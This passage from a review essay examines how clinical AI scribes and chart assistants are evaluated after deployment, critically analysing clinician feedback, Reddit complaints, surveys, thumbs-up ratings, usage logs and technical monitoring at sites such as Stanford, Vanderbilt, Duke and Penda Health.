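| Command generation | 42 | 39.3% | Plans that were too brief, gaps in questionnaires | 2 improvements, 2 customization requests, 2 cases of customer education |
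| Strengths | 26 | 24.3% | Good histories and mental status exams | None |
| Workflow and session control | 22 | 20.6% | Trouble with the controls and the tool's states | 3 improvements, 2 feature requests |
| Granularity | 18 | 16.8% | Notes that were nearly verbatim or too compressed | 5 cases of customer education, 2 customization requests |
| Speaker misattribution | 8 | 7.5% | One person's words or history credited to another | 1 improvement |

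Most of the complaints were about the text. In command generation, which turns the conversation into chart entries, one clinician liked the history and the mental status exam but got a plan of "just one sentence". Another reported that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. A good rubric should catch both, but it is much less likely to catch the issues clinicians raised with workflow and session control, which made up about a quarter of the 90 mentions of problems.

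Workflow comments led to three of the six improvements listed, more than any other theme. The paper lists only 19 outcomes for the 90 mentions. One change can address many comments, so Canvas didn't necessarily ignore the rest, but readers can't tell what happened to them.

### The paused recording

In one of the 22 workflow comments, a user complained about paused recordings: "If paused, cannot stop it from that state." Shah and colleagues quote no other comment from this group, so it isn't clear how many users had the same problem.

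When developers can reliably reproduce a fault, a single comment is enough reason to fix it. A complaint that an AI scribe confused two speakers is harder to act on, because the mistake might have happened only once or might affect one visit in ten.

Canvas replaced the text buttons with three icons, Play, Pause and Stop, that stay on the screen. It also added a status indicator and rearranged the tabs to make the transcript easier to find. A doctor can now glance at the transcript to check that the scribe is picking up the conversation, though this still means looking away from the patient. The rubric benchmark doesn't involve using the controls, so it couldn't show whether the new ones were better.

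Shah and colleagues give the ability to resume a recording after pressing Stop as an example of a feature request. According to Canvas Medical's instructions from December 2025, Hyperscribe still couldn't do this. Its Stop button is also always on the screen, which might lead clinicians to end some recordings by accident. In contrast, Abridge's *Pause and Resume a Recording* describes a "Finish Later" button, which saves the recording so that the clinician can see another patient and resume it from a list.

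### How Canvas handled the comments

When Canvas's project team investigated a comment, it could record one of six outcomes. The team could make an improvement, ask the customer for more information, explain how the software was meant to work, log a feature request, set up a customization for one organization, or open a longer investigation.

The explanations, which Canvas calls "customer education", covered cases where the system worked as designed but the user expected something else. The paper's example is a clinician who expected a field to fill in automatically when it needed a manual trigger. If several clinicians make the same wrong assumption, the design may be at fault even though the software works as intended. Customer education accounts for five of the seven outcomes listed for comments about the level of detail, and none of the seven was an improvement.

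The most alarming item is "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)", which the paper gives as an example of a longer investigation. This means that one patient's information appears in another patient's session or chart. A doctor could then treat someone based on another patient's allergies, and that other patient would have lost some privacy. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, whether wrong information reached a chart, or what the investigation found. None of the outcomes listed by theme is a longer investigation, so this case isn't among them.

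Counting comments by theme is a poor way to find a rare but serious problem. One report of patients being mixed up would be less than 1% of the 107 comments, but it should worry a clinic more than all 18 comments about the level of detail. Replaying stored cases could also miss the mix-up if it happens only when one live session follows another.

### From 79% error reports to 30%

In September, 78.6% of the comments were error reports and 14.3% were positive. By December, error reports had fallen to 30.0% and positive comments had risen to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that Canvas was fixing the problems users reported.

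The timing of some changes supports them. Complaints about short plans almost disappeared after a November release that included work on fuller plans. (The paper gives the release's year as 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, but only 2025 fits the dates of the comments.) Comments about misattribution fell to two after Canvas rewrote a prompt and changed its speech-to-text provider.

The paper doesn't give the number of comments in each month, but the percentages limit the possible totals. The smallest total that produces both September figures is 14, with 11 error reports and two positive comments. For December it is 20, with six error reports and nine positive comments. The real totals could be multiples of these. The next table shows the 95% confidence interval for the share of error reports at each total, which is a range of plausible values for the underlying share.

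| Possible totals | September error reports | 95% interval | December error reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 11 of 14 | 52–92% | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |
| Twice as many | 22 of 28 | 60–90% | 12 of 40 | 18–45% |

The two intervals meet at about 52% with the smallest totals and are clearly separated with larger ones. Even with 14 and 20 comments, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. If the underlying share hadn't changed and the comments were independent, a difference this large would occur a little over 1% of the time.

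However, the comments aren't independent if the same people wrote several of them, and this effect can be large. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, left in Abridge's app. The 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 visits and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Of the physicians, 415 wrote no comments, while one wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

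Many of the San Francisco comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so often. When the team kept no more than ten comments from each physician, a group of 13 comments about sleep disorders remained, so at least one other physician must have contributed to it. But without knowing who wrote each comment, a reader could easily have concluded that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine.

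Shah and colleagues don't say how many people wrote the 107 comments on Hyperscribe. One unhappy clinician could have written eight of the 11 error reports in September and then stopped using the tool. Without that person, three of the remaining six September comments would be error reports, or 50%, and most of the decline in that share by December would have come from one person leaving. The share would also have fallen if Canvas had fixed that clinician's problems.

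The number of sessions is missing too. If 11 error reports came from 200 sessions in September and six from 100 in December, the rate of error reports would have risen from 5.5% to 6% of sessions. Their share of the comments could still fall from 79% to 30%, because that share also depends on how many people send praise or requests. Shah and colleagues argue that steady feedback shows users were still engaged, but readers would need the monthly totals to check this.

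For the same reason, the 22 workflow comments don't show how common workflow failures are. At the San Francisco rate of commenting, 107 comments would represent about 11,500 sessions, and 22 would be 0.2% of those sessions. If Hyperscribe's users commented on one session in ten, the 22 comments would represent 2% of sessions. In either case, the true rate of problems is probably higher, because a busy doctor may work around a problem without reporting it.

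The company's stake in the results matters here because the trend depends on how each comment was classified, and the paper doesn't mention an outside check. Canvas counts a wish to resume after Stop as a feature request, but a doctor who has just lost the end of a visit might well call it an error. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent enthusiastic users willing to write detailed feedback.

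### What a feedback box invites

Many of the Hyperscribe comments were about the controls, but almost all of the San Francisco comments were about the text. Part of the reason may be that Abridge's app collected feedback on the note from a particular visit, so a doctor whose recording had vanished might have had no note to comment on.

Dai and colleagues were looking for risks to patient safety, so they removed 77 comments that seemed irrelevant before their main analysis. These included 22 that praised the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome", and 14 fragments such as "Hi" and "two things:". One of the fragments was "could not use". Discarding that comment makes sense in a study of errors in notes, because it has no information about the text, but researchers studying workflow would have good reason to call the doctor and ask what happened.

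### Complaints on Reddit

Clinicians also discuss scribes in places that vendors don't control. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) draws on 2,267 passages extracted from 952 posts and comments in 162 threads on four Reddit forums for clinicians. The forums cover general medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and residency (the years of specialist training after medical school). The passages date from 2023 to 2025, and about two-thirds are from 2025.

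Contributors complained that scribes misheard words, confused male and female patients, left out details and invented others, all errors familiar to anyone who has graded AI notes. But they also described workflow failures that a grader of finished notes would never see. One lost several visits because the app crashed during the appointment. Others described computers that froze, or a scribe too demanding for a slow clinic machine. Another said finishing notes could still take more than 20 minutes at the end of the day. Short delays seemed to bother people less, and one contributor was content to wait 10 to 15 seconds for a note.

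Many complaints were about copying. When one contributor pasted notes into Epic, a widely used EHR, the formatting broke and stray markup appeared around every word in bold. A user of the scribe Heidi found that its copy button distorted the layout, but selecting the text by hand and copying it worked. Another contributor found it frustrating to copy a note because the scribe put each section in a separate place. Even a scribe that wrote good prose might leave the EHR's structured fields empty, so somebody still had to fill them in.

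Atiku and colleagues argue that poor integration can also make the record less accurate. When doctors have to move a note between systems, they argue, those short of time treat checking it as optional, so mistakes are more likely to remain. One contributor said that every note needs careful review but doesn't always get it. The argument is plausible, but the study didn't compare error counts in notes from integrated and stand-alone scribes.

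The 2,267 passages are not evidence of how common any of these problems are. Of the 93 search phrases, 80 combined a product's name with a word such as "error", "wrong", "hallucination", "workflow" or "integration". Software then kept only passages that mentioned a failure, a way of dealing with one, or a stage of the workflow. A single long post could supply up to eight passages. A search like this will return many complaints even if most users are happy. Some contributors were clearly happy, including one who reported spending about 80% less time on documentation and another who had never seen the scribe invent anything.

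Nobody verified that the contributors were clinicians or that the events took place. Atiku and colleagues paraphrased the quotations to make the posts harder to trace, so the exact wording is weak evidence. A few of the quotations read as if a vendor had written them. In one, the writer uses "we" when listing the privacy laws a product complies with, and in another, the writer says that "we" produce treatment recommendations from the transcript.

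Even so, unverified accounts are useful for finding out what can go wrong. A developer who reads that a copy button distorts notes in a particular EHR can test the claim in a minute, whoever wrote the post. Showing that crashes are common, however, requires other evidence.

### What surveys and interviews add

*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey by Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), had a better check on who was answering because it recruited British GPs through Doctors.net.uk, a network that verifies its members' medical registration. Of the 1,003 GPs who responded, 141 used an AI scribe. Among these users, 80% said it reduced their documentation time, and 55% rated its notes better than standard ones. While 32% found errors often or always, 52% described the errors they saw as insignificant or minor.

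The GPs sound much happier than the Reddit contributors, but the two studies covered different topics. The survey's fixed questions were about errors, note quality, workload and consent, so GPs could raise crashes, lost recordings or copying only in an optional comment box. Only 29 GPs left substantive comments, totalling 689 words. The detailed questions also went only to current users, so GPs who had tried a scribe and stopped using it couldn't explain why.

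Interviews let people explain themselves more fully. *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (Shah, Crowell and colleagues, 2025), from a separate team at Stanford, reports interviews with 22 of the 50 physicians eligible after a 2023–24 pilot of Microsoft's DAX Copilot. The team counted the positive, neutral and negative remarks on each subject.

| Subject | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
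|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | 28 | 4 | 13 |
| Changes to workflow | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| How the scribe constructed the note | 2 | 7 | 36 |

These physicians were mostly unhappy with the text but still found the scribe a relief. One said, "I don't know if it saved time, but it saved anxiety." A scribe with mediocre notes may still make the day easier, so a rubric score could mislead a buyer in either direction. The remarks on workflow were evenly split. One physician's main obstacle was remembering to bring a phone into the room, because the scribe recorded through it.

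In a pilot at the University of Pennsylvania, clinicians found an ambient scribe easy to use, but many wouldn't recommend it. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 76.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend the scribe, 13 of the 37 who responded gave it 9 or 10 out of 10, and another 13 gave it 6 or less, a split that the usability score alone would have hidden. Their written comments help explain it. Some said they saved time every day, while others said they spent as long correcting the draft as they would have spent writing the note.

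*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a 16-week trial at an Australian health service, found that staff mostly had a good experience. On average, they accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs into the record without changes. This could mean the outputs were good or that staff didn't check them carefully.

### Does integration solve the copying problem?

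Several Reddit contributors thought a direct connection to the EHR would solve the copying problem. Studies of users in Europe suggest that whether it does depends on the note and on how well the connection works.

van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, studied 12 Dutch GPs, only two of whom had a scribe linked directly to the EHR. Most of the others described copying and pasting as a minor inconvenience, although GPs who were less confident with computers found it more of a burden. The direct link saved an estimated 4.4 seconds more per consultation, with a 95% interval from 33 seconds saved to 26 seconds lost. With only two GPs using the link, the study could easily have missed a useful difference.

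This may conflict with the Reddit complaints less than it seems to. A GP who pastes a short summary into one box does much less work than a doctor who copies several sections separately and fixes the formatting. The Dutch GPs also used the scribe for only two days, which may be too short for a small chore to become annoying.

In the Dutch interviews, GPs described other problems that a count of clicks would miss. Those without the direct link sometimes forgot to switch the scribe on, especially in urgent or complex cases. An evaluation of finished notes alone would therefore tend to leave out some of the hardest visits. A few GPs normally typed their notes while the patient undressed for an examination, but with the scribe they just waited. Others found it awkward to make a referral during the visit, because they needed a completed summary while they were still discussing the plan.

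In England, an integrated scribe was less popular than a stand-alone one, even though the stand-alone scribe created extra copying. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 45 people, including clinicians, managers, vendors and medical secretaries, and 16 hours of observed consultations. Researchers watched one hospital clinician copy the patient's history, medications and test results from the EHR into the stand-alone scribe, and clinicians then had to copy its output back into the EHR.

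Yet people who had already used the stand-alone product generally preferred it to the integrated one. They could adapt its templates themselves, whereas the supplier had to validate and test any change to the integrated product. Clinicians also had to cut unnecessary detail from the integrated scribe's summaries and add missing information such as medication doses. One GP said reading the summary of the last consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. Some primary care staff stopped using the integrated scribe before the pilot ended, and no participant supported a full rollout at that stage. Researchers returned only about a month after the first interviews, so the scribe may have improved later as its templates improved.

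The medical secretaries also did some of the extra work. They helped restructure and complete the scribe's output after the visit and dealt with referral forms that the scribe couldn't fill in. One estimated that there could be 50 types of form. A comment box in the clinician's app would probably miss most of this work.

### Clinicians who don't send feedback

People who object most strongly to an AI scribe may be the least likely to comment on it. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues deliberately included them in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026). They interviewed 25 physicians at the University of California, Davis, where any physician in the clinics could choose to use Abridge. Seven had never used it, nine used it for up to ten notes a week, and nine used it more often.

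One physician gave the scribe back because it slowed them down. Another, who normally copied the previous note and updated it, ended up deleting and redoing what the scribe added. Some physicians refused to help improve the product. One described being asked for "free labor", and another had heard that the scribe might learn from corrections but "wasn't getting paid to train it". Even a prominent feedback button would not have captured these physicians' views.

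Other physicians changed how they worked. Some recited the patient's medical history to the scribe before entering the room because the scribe didn't draw on old records. One announced each new topic during the visit so the draft would have separate paragraphs. These habits should improve the notes and could raise their rubric scores, but part of the improvement comes from the doctors' extra effort.

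Some of the complaints may also have had a simple remedy, because the 11-minute training video that every user had to watch covered many of the problems physicians raised in the interviews. Some physicians remembered nothing specific from the video, and others didn't recall watching it. Abridge could reasonably attribute these complaints to a need for customer education, but if so many people forget the instructions, it may be better to put them in the product.

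Studies that recruit experienced users will include fewer clinicians who tried an AI scribe a few times and lost interest. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* drew its 30 interviewees from clinicians who had used a scribe for more than 50 visits or who championed such technology. Only 99 of the 163 active users qualified. This criterion makes sense for a study of editing, since interviewees need to have edited many drafts, but it leaves out those who lost interest early.

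Surveys of scribe adopters can also miss workflow problems. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, 81% of adopters said they had a suitable environment for using a scribe, but one interviewee had struggled even to try one because many of the places they worked had poor reception. Users may report such problems to a support desk before they tell a researcher. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports on support needs and clinicians' feedback after a health system gave thousands of clinicians a scribe on the same day.

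## Ratings, usage logs, support records and technical monitoring

Few clinicians will type a comment about an AI tool, but clicking a thumbs-up takes a second, and software can log sessions automatically. Health systems can therefore collect ratings and logs from thousands of people. Stanford, Vanderbilt and Duke have published results from this kind of data.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down at Stanford

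Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied ratings of an AI assistant built into Stanford's EHR. The assistant doesn't record visits. Clinicians ask it questions about a patient's chart, and after each answer they can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and add a comment. Between September 2025 and April 2026 the system logged 74,729 interactions, and users rated 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. (The paper's section on limitations calls this 1.6% of users, but the counts are of interactions.)

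Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, saw the same reluctance in a hospital chatbot pilot. They suggest that clinicians on busy wards put patients first and saw little point in endorsing an answer that was merely good enough, and that each extra click needed to explain a rating put more of them off.

Some groups also rate much more than others. Residents at Stanford used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it more than most groups did. Unell and colleagues removed follow-up questions, incomplete records and test queries, which left 878 ratings, including 346 from physicians, 189 from registered nurses and only 21 from residents. A team that relied on the ratings to decide what to fix could easily overlook a problem that mainly affects residents.

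A third of the 878 ratings were thumbs-down, but the share varied by role. Nurse practitioners gave a thumbs-down to 17% of the answers they rated, physicians to 33%, and patient flow coordinators, who help arrange beds and transfers, to 69%. In the cardiology department, physicians gave a thumbs-down to 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners to 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission for cardiogenic shock. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians may want more detail, while nurse practitioners may find a general summary sufficient. That is plausible, but the physicians may also have rated only the answers that annoyed them. The paper doesn't report how many people gave these 50 ratings, so one nurse practitioner could have given many of the 40.

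### Predicting a thumbs-down before the answer exists

Unell and colleagues then trained a model to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would reject the answer. An accurate prediction would let the assistant warn the user, run extra checks or decline to answer.

The model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that combines weighted inputs into a probability. Its inputs were the question (converted into numbers that represent its meaning), the user's role, the department, and which of two language models would write the answer. The team trained it on the first eight weeks of ratings and used the next four to choose the inputs and settings. They tested it on the following 19 weeks, retraining it each week on the ratings that had come in.

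The AUROC was 0.719 with all the inputs, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. It was 0.618 with the question alone, and 0.715 with the user's role, department and language model but no question. Adding the question to the other inputs therefore improved the prediction very little.

Role and department could help the model predict ratings because departments ask for different things, some users expect more detail, and some people rate more harshly. The model can use these differences without separating them, but a developer needs to know which one applies. If case managers reject 65% of answers because the assistant can't find discharge paperwork, the developer can fix that, but there may be much less to fix if case managers only rate answers when something goes wrong.

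The team also used GPT-4.1 to predict how likely the user was to accept an answer. It did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.53 at most, even when given the user's role and department. GPT-4.1 was given the question but not the answer, so this result doesn't test rubric grading. It also had no past ratings to learn from, while the logistic regression had hundreds. Still, the comparison suggests that a hospital's own ratings, though sparse, contain information about its users that a general-purpose model can't infer.

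The usefulness of the predictions depends on the threshold the hospital sets for flagging an answer. Users rejected 168 of the 427 rated answers in the test period.

| Threshold | Answers flagged | Rejected answers caught | Accepted answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 of 168 | 3 of 259 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 of 168 | 125 of 259 |
| Lenient | 415 | 167 of 168 | 248 of 259 |

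With the strict threshold, the assistant could decline a few questions and rarely be wrong to do so, but it would miss 87% of the rejections. Unell and colleagues propose the lenient threshold for warnings and extra checks because it catches 99% of rejections. But it also flags 97% of all answers, so a hospital could get much the same result by checking everything, and users would soon learn to ignore a warning that nearly always appears.

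### How many ratings would a fault produce?

Suppose a fault, such as loading the wrong date range from the chart, affected a random 1% of the Stanford interactions, or about 747. Users rated 1.6% of interactions on average, so they would have rated about 12 of the affected ones, or one every two or three weeks. Even if all 12 ratings were thumbs-down, they would be mixed in with nearly 400 others about unrelated problems, many without a comment.

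If the fault mainly affected people who seldom rate, say at a fifth of the average rate, the 747 interactions would produce only two or three ratings. Even at the average rate, a fault in one interaction per thousand would affect about 75 interactions and produce roughly one rating, with about a 30% chance of none. That risk might be tolerable for a clumsy layout, but ratings would be a poor way to discover that the assistant sometimes opens another patient's chart.

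Ratings are also slow to reveal a bad software update. The Stanford test period averaged about 22 usable ratings a week. If the true share of thumbs-down was one in three, the weekly share would vary by chance from roughly 14% to 53%, so an update that raised the true share to half might go unnoticed for weeks. Changes within a single department would be even harder to detect, because the 878 ratings covered 129 departments. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should detect changes in performance with formal statistical tests instead of the manual, sporadic checks common today.

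The buttons also appear only after an answer. If the assistant freezes or the user gives up waiting, there is nothing to rate.

Asking everyone for more ratings would add clicks to a tool meant to save time. Asking after a random one in 20 interactions would probably be better. If half the users replied, Stanford would have collected about 1,870 ratings over the same period, more than it got, and it would know who had declined to answer. Griot and colleagues suggest also logging indirect signs, such as the time until the user's next question. These require no effort from the user but are hard to interpret, since a quick second question could mean that the first answer was useless or that it was clear enough to read quickly.

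### Approval is a weak check on accuracy

Users may also approve answers that are wrong. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the first months of ChatEHR, Stanford's assistant for asking questions about charts. Users gave positive ratings to 72.6% of the summaries of patients' clinical histories that they rated. The team also had a language model compare 719 summaries with the patients' records. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, including 0.73 that had no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

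The two results come from different samples, so they don't show that users approved the faulty summaries. But a doctor who asks for a summary to avoid reading years of notes would have trouble noticing a wrong lab value. When the team manually reviewed errors from an earlier pilot, they often found confused numbers, events in the wrong order, or actions attributed to the wrong person. A rubric or fact-check is much better suited to finding these errors than a thumbs-up button.

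Ratings also varied with the wording of the request. They were positive 67.3% of the time when users asked the assistant to "summarize" a patient's history, and 77.3% of the time when users asked for the same thing as a question. A hospital comparing two months of ratings would therefore need to check that users phrased their requests the same way in both. ChatEHR's use has grown from about 23,000 sessions in its first three months to more than 150,000 by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

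### Thirty-four help-desk tickets at Vanderbilt

Support records have a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide that a problem is worth reporting. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to Microsoft's ambient scribe on 15 January 2025, with optional training. The clinicians recorded visits with the EHR's phone app, and a draft appeared in their note template within minutes.

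By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe and the help desk had received 34 tickets about it, or about one for every 36 users. Most tickets were about access, note generation, setup and training. The team identified no critical or safety events.

The survey results were also good. Of the 209 clinicians who responded, 79.0% said their documentation had improved, 9.1% said it had got worse, and 90.9% would have been disappointed to lose the scribe. On average, they estimated that it saved six minutes per visit.

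However, only 20.1% of visit notes used the scribe in the last week of March, and about half the clinicians with access had never tried it. The survey went to 947 people who had used it at least once, and 22.1% of them replied. So about 190 respondents would miss the scribe, or 8% of the clinicians with access. Some of the others may like it just as much, but the survey can't show this. According to the paper, enthusiastic users may also have been more likely to respond.

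The 34 tickets are good evidence that the support staff could cope with launching everywhere on one day, which had been one of the main worries, but weak evidence that the scribe suited people's work. Vanderbilt's staff learned more about that by going to the clinics. Hardly anyone came to the support booths they had set up, so they began visiting several clinics at a time to help users and find out why others weren't using the scribe.

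Some clinicians had an Android phone, which the scribe didn't support. Others didn't know the scribe existed, had no time to set it up, were happy with their current routine, or didn't want to use AI for documentation. Few of them would contact a help desk, and none had produced an AI note to score.

Those who had tried the scribe but used it little or stopped gave different reasons. Many concerned the text, which they found too long, wrong in places, in the wrong style, or too crude for patients with many problems. A rubric could detect most of these faults. But some clinicians normally updated a copy of their previous note, which the scribe didn't allow, and some patients and clinicians were uneasy about recording. Others found that editing the draft took longer than their usual method, which might happen even with a good draft if the doctor already had an efficient routine. The paper doesn't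 report how many people gave each reason.

Vanderbilt's adoption rate also depends heavily on how adoption is defined. About 51% of clinicians with access had used the scribe at least once and about 43% had used it in the previous 30 days, but it contributed to only a fifth of notes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the Cleveland Clinic's account, points out that some benefits increase with the proportion of visits in which clinicians use the scribe. Reporting only the share of clinicians who have ever tried it could therefore make the benefits look much more widespread than they are.

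The gap was wider in a smaller clinic. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, ten of 29 clinicians tried a scribe, and they used it in 427 of 11,544 visits (3.7%). One clinician accounted for 293 of the 427. The researchers asked only the six repeat users for comments, and all six replied. They did not ask the clinicians who had tried the scribe once or twice or had never started.

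### Duke's usage logs

Duke University's health system has published one of the more detailed sets of usage logs, for Scout, an assistant that answers questions about a patient's chart and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users over 11 months. A task is one request about one patient, such as "summarize this admission".

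Usage logs cover people who don't answer surveys, and they record what users did rather than what users remember doing. But often either a satisfied user or a frustrated one could have produced the same entry.

| What Scout's records show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| Of 833 people with early access, 126 never used it | Whether they forgot, saw no need or had trouble getting in |
| Six months after first use, 45.9% of users were active | Whether the others disliked it, changed jobs or had no suitable patients |
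| In one June week, tasks rose 54.9% while active users rose 8.8% | Whether people had found new uses or were repeating failed requests |
| The median response took 39.9 seconds, and one in ten took more than 153 seconds | Whether users waited, did something else or gave up |

The label "power user" has the same problem. Yeh and colleagues gave it to the top fifth of users by tasks per active day, who together ran 59.0% of all tasks. But 64 of these 527 people used Scout on only one day. Some may have had a single big job, while others may have tried repeatedly to get a decent answer and never returned.

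The logs could help distinguish these cases because they include the text of each request. A user who sends the same request about the same patient three times in five minutes has probably run into trouble. Yeh and colleagues tracked requests that users repeated across different patients, since these suggest a useful routine, but grouped exact repeats within one patient's record under a general "other" category. Counting these same-patient repeats separately would be an easy way to look for failed attempts.

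The response times also leave out some tasks that may have gone badly. Of the 73,969 tasks analyzed, only 66,286 had a recorded response, and the paper doesn't explain the other 7,683 (about 10%). The system may have failed, users may have closed the window, or the logging may have missed some responses. If users abandoned many of these tasks after waiting two minutes, typical waits were longer than the published median.

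Duke used its logs to make the tool cheaper. Tasks that searched a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for those limited to 30 days, so the team replaced the "all-time" option with a two-year window. Users could still search further back by entering dates. The logs show the saving, but they can't show how often a doctor now misses something from three years ago because entering dates is a nuisance.

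People found both defects the paper describes. In April 2026, clinicians reviewing draft discharge summaries noticed that Scout sometimes added up medication doses wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only someone who knew how doctors write prescriptions would spot the mistake. The team changed Scout's instructions to require copying doses word for word and forbid calculations. In May, testers found that a search could fail partway through and leave Scout to write an answer without evidence. Duke fixed this and replaced its informal reporting channels with an error-reporting form inside the tool.

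Duke logs each use of a saved request along with the answer and its sources, so if a request proves faulty, the team can identify the users it may have affected. But Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete record of incidents and didn't establish Scout's effects on safety or quality.

User surveys can explain some of what appears in a log. Duke surveyed 100 early Scout users in May 2026, and their average frustration score was 25 out of 100. The team didn't link the answers to the logs, so readers can't tell whether the most frustrated users also got the slowest responses.

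Another option is to record what clinicians do after seeing the output. Shah, Ambers and colleagues did this for an automatic screen for patients who might be suited to inpatient hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed as suitable received a referral. Ratings of the output alone would suggest that the screen works well. The low referral rate might reflect a problem later in the process, but it may also reflect patients' wishes or Stanford's lack of a dedicated hospice unit. Researchers at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, similarly measured how often clinicians ignored an AI tool's alerts.

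### Delays, errors and retries

Technical monitoring automatically records delays, errors, retries and use in a running system, without asking users for their opinions. Yet many products have no plan for it or for any other follow-up. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, had a plan for surveillance after launch.

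Timing each step can show which part of a system keeps people waiting. In its first months, ChatEHR answered more than half of queries in under 20 seconds, but those about large records took up to 50 seconds. Shah, Ambers and colleagues found that assembling the patient's record took about two-thirds of that time. A faster connection to the chart would therefore have helped more than a faster language model, and nobody could have learned this from reading the answers.

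In logs from live use, Hyperscribe's median processing time was 8.1 seconds per segment of audio. The slowest step, finding the instructions in the transcript, took a median of 5.9 seconds, and more than 16.3 seconds for one segment in 20. Most processing happens during the visit, so the clinician mainly waits for the last segment. For a doctor with 20 visits a day, about one of those last segments would take more than 16 seconds at this step alone. Shah and colleagues, who developed Hyperscribe, consider the delays clinically acceptable, but they report no test of how long clinicians will wait.

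Tracking response delays also affected which models Canvas used. Canvas excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from live use because they were too slow and unpredictable. These models might write better notes, so a team guided only by rubric scores could well have chosen them.

Errors occurred in 6.6% of benchmark attempts, mostly because the language model's output was in an unexpected format or contained the wrong type of data. Hyperscribe retries up to three times if its connection to the model fails, and up to three times if the output is badly formatted. These retries resolved 94.2% of errors, bringing the completion rate to 99.6%.

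Unlike the delays, these rates come from runs on stored transcripts, so a live system could lose far more than 0.4% of its notes. The completion rate also counts a note that needed several retries the same as one that worked the first time, though a clinician waiting for it would notice the delay.

A completed note can also be wrong. Failed connections and malformed data trigger retries, but a well-formed entry that records a father's illness as the patient's own does not. The logs can help developers trace such a mistake once someone has reported it, but the paper doesn't describe any record of which buttons users press.

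Even a record of every button press would not have triggered an alert about the missing Stop button. Error monitoring detects software that doesn't do what its programmers specified, and this software worked as specified. A dashboard would count Resume and then Stop as two successful commands and a completed session.

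## Studies in working clinics

Usage logs record what happens while clinicians use an AI tool, but they can't show how the same clinicians would have worked without it. Finding that out requires a comparison group doing similar work in the same clinics. Researchers have run studies with comparison groups on ambient scribes in the United States and on a tool in Kenya that checks clinicians' decisions.

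### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks what the officers enter in the electronic health record for mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The officer says she would have missed the sound on any other day, and she credits AI Consult for catching it.

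The first version of Penda's clinical decision support tool, from 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and scored the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and couldn't assess the remaining one. Despite these high scores, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

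Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, a language model (GPT-4o) reviews the record and returns a color. A green checkmark means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

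Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right, and the timing could cause problems even when the advice was good. An early design checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another design, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, half-written section, which produced another red alert. Before Penda added the green checkmark, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning appeared.

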